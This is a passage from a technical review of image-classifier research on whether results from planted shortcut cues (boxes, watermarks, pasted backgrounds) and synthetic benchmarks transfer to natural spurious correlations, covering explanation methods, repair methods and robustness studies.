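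The main result compares cases with almost equal total responses. The largest of evidence, contradiction and fragility matched a behavior the network actually showed in 96.4% of them, while total response scored 35.0%. Part of this agreement is built in, because the comparison counts a case as fragile only if the final difference is below 0.02, and DECAF uses the same cutoff to decide whether a response counts as fragility. Total response also can't favor any of the three categories, so it could only have scored about a third. When another test compared cases within narrow ranges of total response, the advantage was much smaller, with an average AUROC of 0.677 against 0.517.

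The figures for fragility are also hard to reconcile with the method. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.878 for fragility and 0.433 for total response in finding pairs that react to further background changes such as blur or noise. According to the method description, this test includes only pairs with a final difference below 0.02. For those pairs, fragility equals total response by definition, so both should have the same AUROC.

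A more persuasive result is that the total response grew by about 80% when the images appeared region by region instead of all at once, although the finished images were identical. Rankings of the 72 networks by total response hardly agreed between the two ways of showing the images (correlations of 0.17 and 0.26 for two kinds of background change), while rankings by evidence agreed well (0.86 and 0.77). An explanation based on total response could therefore describe the same networks differently for reasons unrelated to rendering.

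### Parts, patches and classes

Rendering is only one of the differences between the FunnyBirds and ImageNet results. A bird has five parts, all of which belong to the object, while a grid patch may hold half a dog and some grass. Ranking fewer pieces is also easier. On ImageNet, scores were higher with 4 patches than with 16, and with 64 patches most methods fell between 0 and 0.06. The sizes of correlations on five parts and on 16 patches therefore can't be compared directly, even on the same scale.

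You's results show another difference. The scores below are what an explanation would get if it gave the exact size of the change in the logit after each removal, but not whether the logit rose or fell.

| What the test removes | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered bird parts | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet patches | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.06 |

Ranking removals by the size of the logit change alone would score 1 if every removal lowered the logit, and about 0 if rises and falls were equally common and equally large. Removing a bird part evidently almost always lowers the logit of VGG16 and the transformer. On photographs, blanking a patch seems to raise the transformer's logit about as often as it lowers it. An explanation of the transformer must therefore get the direction of the change right on photographs, while direction hardly matters on the rendered birds.

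This may be why the transformer is easier to explain than ResNet-50 on the rendered birds but not on photographs. After the extra training, the transformer also lost the least accuracy when the most damaging patch in each photograph was blanked. Its accuracy fell by 18 percentage points, compared with 23 for ResNet-50 and 26 for VGG16. Small effects in both directions are hard to rank in any kind of image.

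PartImageNet has both photographs and parts, so it gives a rough idea of how much parts matter. RISE scored slightly above Integrated Gradients there, as it did on the birds, but well below it on ImageNet patches. The reversal may therefore come from the switch to patches rather than to photographs. However, the gap on PartImageNet is only 0.01, and KernelSHAP did much better there than on the birds, so the part-based tests don't agree on everything.

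The classification tasks also differ. The birds have 50 classes that share a small stock of parts, and the networks learned to spread their predictions across classes when parts were missing. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and Hesse and colleagues blanked at most one patch without changing the label. The bird networks classified at least 94% of complete birds correctly, while the ImageNet versions of ResNet-50, VGG16 and the transformer reached 72% to 83% on intact photographs. Because the bird networks started from weights learned on ImageNet, their results may agree better with those on photographs than the results of networks trained only on rendered birds would.

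A cleaner experiment would apply the IDSDS grid to the FunnyBirds images, with the same extra training and the same 19 methods, so that only the images and their classes would differ. A second test could remove parts instead of patches from the same birds to show how much that choice changes the ranking.

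## How planted shortcuts differ from shortcuts in natural data

A developer who tests a method on a green box beside a cartoon bird usually wants to know whether it would also work on a ruler in a skin photograph. Going from one to the other takes three assumptions:

1. The planted cue resembles natural shortcuts in every way that affects the result.
2. Networks learn planted and natural cues by the same process.
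3. The method works or fails because of something both kinds of cue share, and not because of something that only the experiment provides.

The evidence is better for the claim about learning than for the other two.

### Several cues at once

Most experiments with planted shortcuts use a single cue. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built UrbanCars to test two at once. They pasted city cars, such as sedans, and country cars, such as trucks, onto photographs of city or country scenes and put a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, beside each car. The scene and the object each match the type of car in 95% of the training images, so only 0.25% of the images contradict both.

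An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 97.6% of the cars correctly when the test images had the same mixture as the training images. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was misleading, by 11.2 when only the object was, and by 69.2 when both were. Methods that reduced reliance on one cue often increased reliance on the other. With labels for the background alone, the reweighting method Group DRO cut the background drop from 14.6 to 4.2 points but raised the object drop from 11.3 to 26.9.

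Methods that infer the cue from a network's early mistakes had the same problem. After one pass through the data, the network relied mostly on the background, and after two it relied on both cues about equally. JTT gives extra weight to the images an early version of the network got wrong. It therefore increased reliance on the object cue when it used the network from after the first pass, and on the background cue when it used the network from after the second.

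Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, derives a condition for this effect in a simple linear model. If a cue agrees with the label in a share p of the training images, its weight is ln(p/(1 − p)). The model adds the weights of cues that point to the right class and subtracts the weights of those that mislead. Suppose the object's shape agrees with the label in 85% of images, the background in 90% and a watermark in 75%, giving weights of about 1.73, 2.20 and 1.10. For an image with a misleading background and a helpful watermark, the sum is 1.73 + 1.10 − 2.20 ≈ 0.6, so the model classifies it correctly. If a repair removes the watermark's influence, the sum becomes 1.73 − 2.20 ≈ −0.5 and the model misclassifies the image. Removing the background's influence instead would leave a positive sum whether the watermark helped or misled.

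Alavi found the same pattern in a deep network trained on real bird photographs pasted onto new scenes, some of them with a watermark. Training the network to ignore the background lowered its accuracy on pictures where only the watermark was misleading from 97.3% to 93.5%. Accuracy on the worst group of pictures still rose, from 66.5% to 93.4%.

ImageNet has a natural watermark shortcut. Many of its training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese, apparently the name of a carton factory or a contact person. When Li and colleagues added a similar watermark to every validation picture, ResNet-50's accuracy across all 1,000 classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

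The evidence that fixing one natural cue strengthens another is much weaker. Training on restyled pictures, which makes texture less useful, increased the watermark's effect on accuracy for the carton class from 30 to 36 points. But ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so the increase is only three pictures. The accuracy lost to misleading backgrounds rose only from 5.19 to 5.66 points. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues retrained just the last layer, which limited how much any method could change the model.

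### Cues without a location

A planted box occupies a known set of pixels, unlike many natural cues. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested whether this matters for heat maps. In their synthetic task, a network has to distinguish images with one cross from images with two, and a small box is in the left or right corner depending on the class. In the test images, the box is in the opposite corner for each class. Networks whose heat maps fell on the crosses did well on the test images.

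The researchers then used two sets of chest X-rays. In one, 90% of the training patients with an enlarged heart had X-rays from the same source. In the other, 90% of the pneumonia cases had X-rays taken from the same direction. The test images reversed both correlations. The researchers created the correlations by choosing which images to include, but the visual differences between sources and directions are natural.

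They compared ordinary training with five methods that use a mask of the relevant area. The table gives the AUROC for separating sick from healthy patients and the overlap between the network's Integrated Gradients map and the mask (1 is a perfect match).

| Method | Source, AUROC | Source, overlap | Direction, AUROC | Direction, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
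| Masked: scramble everything outside the mask | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff: make activations match those for the masked image | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial: stop a second network from telling masked from unmasked | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask: penalize gradients outside the mask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR: an older form of the same penalty | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

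For X-ray direction, ActDiff generalized best but had the worst heat maps. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalization may not be confined to one part of the image. A different machine or angle changes the whole image, including the lungs, so a network can still use the cue from inside the mask. Dembinsky and colleagues had similar difficulty with a tint over the whole image.

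Viviano and colleagues found no link between good heat maps and good generalization on the X-rays. Their averages support this better for direction, where the rank correlation between the two measures across the six methods is −0.31, than for source, where it is 0.67. Six methods is a small sample, and the overlaps for direction are all so low that their order means little. The maps may also be inaccurate.

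### Cues tied to real evidence

A planted green box has nothing to do with birds, but natural shortcuts often appear in a picture because of the object, as Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They split each ImageNet class's logit into components and had a person inspect the ten most promising for each class, along with the training pictures that activated them most. The work took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 misleading features remained across 233 classes. These features included bird feeders for hummingbirds, graffiti for freight cars and eucalyptus for koalas.

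To confirm the features, Neuhaus and colleagues collected real photographs that show the feature without the object. Networks labeled empty feeders "hummingbird". They gave bees on a feeder the same label, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. Feeders have parts that imitate flowers, and real flowers appear with both bees and hummingbirds, so it is hard to separate the shortcut from useful context.

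Their repair, SpuFix, removes a misleading component's contribution to the logit whenever that contribution is positive:

corrected logit = logit − Σ max(contribution of component l, 0)

They measured success by how well the class probability separates genuine pictures of the class from pictures with only the misleading feature, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score of the network used to find the features rose from 0.630 to 0.763. Stronger networks improved less, with one of the most accurate rising from 0.919 to 0.925. The first network's ordinary accuracy fell by 0.6 points, partly because cropping had cut the object, such as a puck, out of some test pictures, so only the surroundings could indicate the right label.

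A designer can imitate this trade-off by making the real evidence weak. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in small photographs with four planted cues, each matching the label 95% of the time. The network was 99.2% accurate when it used both the cues and the animals, but the animals alone were enough for only about 73%. Any repair that stopped the network from relying on the cues therefore had to give up much of its accuracy on ordinary test images.

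### Rare and unknown cues

Planted cues often match the label in 95% of the training images. By contrast, Neuhaus and colleagues found a feeder in 15% of the hummingbird pictures and part of one in another 15%. A network could ignore feeders and lose little accuracy, so the usual test score wouldn't show whether it relied on them.

Natural cues can also be strong. In the training data, hummingbird feeders appear in no other class, so a visible feeder is strong evidence for the class. The carton watermark also belongs to only one class in a thousand, yet it lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by more than a quarter.

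The feeder and the watermark also went unnoticed for years in ImageNet, one of the most heavily studied image collections. An earlier search of all its classes, which looked at single neurons, had missed the feeder. Missing a cue matters because most repairs require knowing what it is. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, warns that the usual tests only confirm that a network avoids particular known shortcuts, and that removing those can push it toward unknown ones.

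### Whether networks learn both in the same way

Some effects of training appear with every kind of data. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Higher learning rates made networks rely less on misleading cues in fully synthetic tasks, in altered versions of standard image sets, and in two sets that they call naturalistic, Waterbirds and CelebA. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds, so only CelebA has a shortcut that nobody planted.

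Alavi's additive rule held in networks as well as in equations. On the cat and dog pictures, it predicted the direction of 97.6% of the significant accuracy changes. On the pasted birds, it was right in all 12 cases with a clear change. These results are good reasons to think that networks weigh planted cues much as the theory describes, but neither test examined cues that occur naturally in data.

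However, researchers usually add a planted cue in the last stage of training, while a natural one may already be present in the pretraining data. CLIP was trained on pictures and captions from the web, not on ImageNet's labels, yet adding the watermark raised its accuracy on cartons by 12 points. Li and colleagues found similar watermarked cartons in LAION, a web collection used to train some CLIP models. A repair aimed at the last stage of training might not remove a cue learned earlier.

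### Tools that exist only in the experiment

Alavi's repair method, PEEL, shows how much a result can depend on the experimenter's tools. It tests edits such as replacing the background, keeps those that change the logit more than harmless edits do, and retrains the network on edited pictures. PEEL also checks a sample of the edits and rejects any type that alters the object itself. A variant, MD-PEEL, derives candidate edits from the network's mistakes.

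MD-PEEL raised accuracy on the worst group to 93.5% on Waterbirds and 94.1% on UrbanCars when it used the exact editing tools that built each benchmark. It reached 80.0% and 72.0% with edits from an image generator, which is what someone with ordinary photographs would have. Across the benchmarks with known backgrounds, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background type. On CelebA, where no exact tool exists, the method did slightly worse than no repair.

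Much of the success on planted cues therefore came from being able to remove those cues. The same concern applies to the concept vectors that Bareeva and colleagues computed from matched pairs of birds with and without a box.

### Ranking the same methods on both kinds of data

Alavi also ran several existing methods on five standard benchmarks under the same conditions. Waterbirds and UrbanCars are pasted together from photographs. Spawrious consists of generated pictures of dogs, with either one misleading location per breed or several. CelebA has a natural shortcut, since few of its blond people are men. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, and its last row compares the ranking of the methods on each benchmark with their ranking on CelebA.

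| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | Spawrious, one | Spawrious, several | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR (last layer only) | 92.2 | 86.9 | 71.9 | 44.1 | 89.9 |
| Group DRO | 86.3 | 80.5 | 80.1 | 40.2 | 87.6 |
| ShortcutProbe: needs no labels for the cue | 85.6 | 88.5 | 55.1 | 32.7 | 82.4 |
| JTT | 80.6 | 71.2 | 53.7 | 26.6 | 49.8 |
| CSI: a second network invents the edits | 74.2 | 24.0 | 55.1 | 34.1 | 48.7 |
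| Ordinary training | 74.1 | 20.0 | 55.1 | 34.1 | 44.8 |
| Rank correlation with CelebA | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.52 | – |

The methods rank in the same order on Waterbirds and CelebA, which is the strongest evidence for transfer in any of these studies. A few of the differences between methods are within the variation between runs, so the match is partly luck. The size of the improvements doesn't transfer, since JTT gained 51 points on UrbanCars and only 5 on CelebA. The fully generated pictures were a poorer guide than the pasted ones, mainly because ShortcutProbe gained nothing on them.

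The results from Li and colleagues are much less favorable. They tested nine methods on the planted backgrounds of UrbanCars and the natural ones of ImageNet. With the better of two settings for JTT and a similar method, EIIL, seven of the nine reduced the accuracy lost to misleading backgrounds on UrbanCars, but all nine increased that loss on ImageNet. The methods' rankings on the two datasets have a correlation of −0.52, or −0.05 with the other setting for JTT and EIIL. Most of the differences on ImageNet are well under a point and could be noise, so the two studies don't flatly contradict each other. The planted sets may predict which methods have a large effect but not how the rest rank.

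In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether difficulty scores for training images can identify the ones that contradict a shortcut. Scores based on the network's prediction errors did better than chance on all five datasets they compared. Scores based on distance from similar images worked well on colored digits and partly on Waterbirds, but on UrbanCars one of them had an average precision of 5.2%, against 5.0% for guessing. UrbanCars is as artificial as Waterbirds, so the distance scores seem to have failed because the pictures were complex, not because of whether someone had planted the cue.

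### The closest large-scale test

Researchers studying robustness, a model's ability to cope with changed images, have tested a similar kind of transfer on a far larger scale. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some conditions altered existing pictures with noise, blur, simulated fog or tiny changes designed to fool a network. Others used unmodified pictures from new sources, such as video frames or a newly collected ImageNet test set.

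More accurate models tend to do better on everything, so the researchers measured the accuracy beyond what a model's ordinary score would predict:

effective robustness = accuracy on the changed images − β(accuracy on ordinary images)

β is a curve fitted to 78 models with standard training. Among the other models, effective robustness on the new ImageNet test set had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to noise, blur and weather (about 6% of the variation), and −0.05 with robustness to the tiny designed changes.

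Robustness to synthetic changes did carry over to some natural ones, and it was most useful when the two were similar. Models trained to resist tiny designed changes also coped better with the small differences between neighboring video frames, by 6.7 points on one set and 4.9 on another, though they were still less accurate on those frames than comparable models without such training. Training on synthetic distortions also helped with ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. Taori and colleagues also found that some individual distortions, such as brightness, predicted natural robustness better than the average of many.

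Training on larger and more varied data helped most with natural changes, though it didn't always help. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) qualifies this by training CLIP on different selections of web images. A model trained only on natural images had much less effective robustness on stylized images than one trained on renditions, while the choice of training images hardly mattered on natural test images. Some of CLIP's apparent robustness therefore came from having seen similar styles in training.

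*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) also found that pretraining raised ResNet18's average accuracy from 62.4% to 81.5% on controlled datasets, but only from 53.9% to 61.6% on real ones. The pretrained ResNet18 roughly matched CausIRL, a method designed to generalize to new conditions, on the controlled datasets (81.5% against 80.8%), but was less accurate on the real ones (61.6% against 65.9%).

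This evidence applies to shortcuts only by analogy, because Taori and colleagues changed the test pictures and did not plant cues in the training data. It still shows that synthetic and natural versions of a problem can have little in common even when they go by the same name.

### What a failure proves

A test with a planted shortcut can still refute a general claim. The claim that heat maps reveal shortcuts also covers easy cases, such as a conspicuous tag that the network is known to use. If the maps mark the tag just as strongly when the network ignores it, as Adebayo and colleagues found on dog photographs, the claim is false, however artificial the tag. A success supports the method only for cues that are about as frequent, as easy to separate from the object and as well known to the user as the planted one.

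The argument from failure holds only if the planted case is no harder than the natural one in anything the method depends on. Alavi's experiments violate this condition in several places. For example, a version of PEEL that retrains only the last layer reached 19.0% on the worst group of cat and dog pictures, but 95.7% on the pasted birds. The cat and dog network had started from random weights and never learned to represent the animals properly, so a new last layer had little to use. The bird network had been pretrained on ImageNet. Anyone who tried the method only on the simpler cat and dog pictures would have rejected it because of a weakness in the network.

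The same cat and dog set has four cues that each mislead in 5% of the images. All four mislead together in 0.05⁴ of them, so the 8,000 training images will usually contain no such image (the expected number is about 0.05). JTT, which works by giving more weight to such images, scored 0.2% on this set, compared with 80.6% on Waterbirds.

In a more extreme case, the cue matches the label perfectly, as the boxes beside the crosses did in the synthetic task by Viviano and colleagues. Nothing in the training data then distinguishes the cue from the real evidence, so a method that learns from counterexamples must fail unless it has outside information. Natural data usually contain some exceptions, like the hummingbirds photographed without a feeder.

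### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to run every method on both planted and natural shortcuts, as Alavi did. Such comparisons are still uncommon. According to the 2024 survey, researchers rarely compare repair methods with relevant alternatives, partly because the methods assume different information about the shortcut. Natural benchmarks are also limited to shortcuts that somebody has found. Neuhaus and colleagues kept only photographs that fooled at least two of four chosen networks, so their set shows that the features can mislead networks, but not how often they do. When the two results disagree, the comparison alone doesn't explain why, as with the rankings of explanation methods on birds and ImageNet patches.

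Inserting artifacts into real photographs keeps the textures and clutter of natural images. The watermark test by Li and colleagues is an especially good example because the network had learned the cue from real data, and the researchers inserted it only to measure its effect. If experimenters also plant the artifact in the training photographs, they keep exact control, but the network learns a cue they chose. Either way, the method suits marks and objects better than differences between hospitals, which can't be cut out and pasted.

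Changing one property at a time is the best way to find out why a result doesn't transfer. Alavi raised the number of cues in the cat and dog pictures from four to eight and changed little else. With eight cues, a shortcut test that checks whether editing a cue changes the network's answer found nothing in three of five runs. A test that measured the change in the logit found all eight. The first test must have missed the cues because they were redundant, so the other seven kept the answer the same when one was edited.

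Viviano and colleagues went from crosses to chest X-rays in one step, so their results can't show which of the many differences broke the link between heat maps and generalization. The FunnyBirds generator could supply the steps in between. A researcher could start with a box beside one species and repeat the test after each change to the cue. The changes could include making the box rarer, replacing it with a change in lighting over the whole scene, adding a second cue, or tying the cue to one of the bird's own parts.
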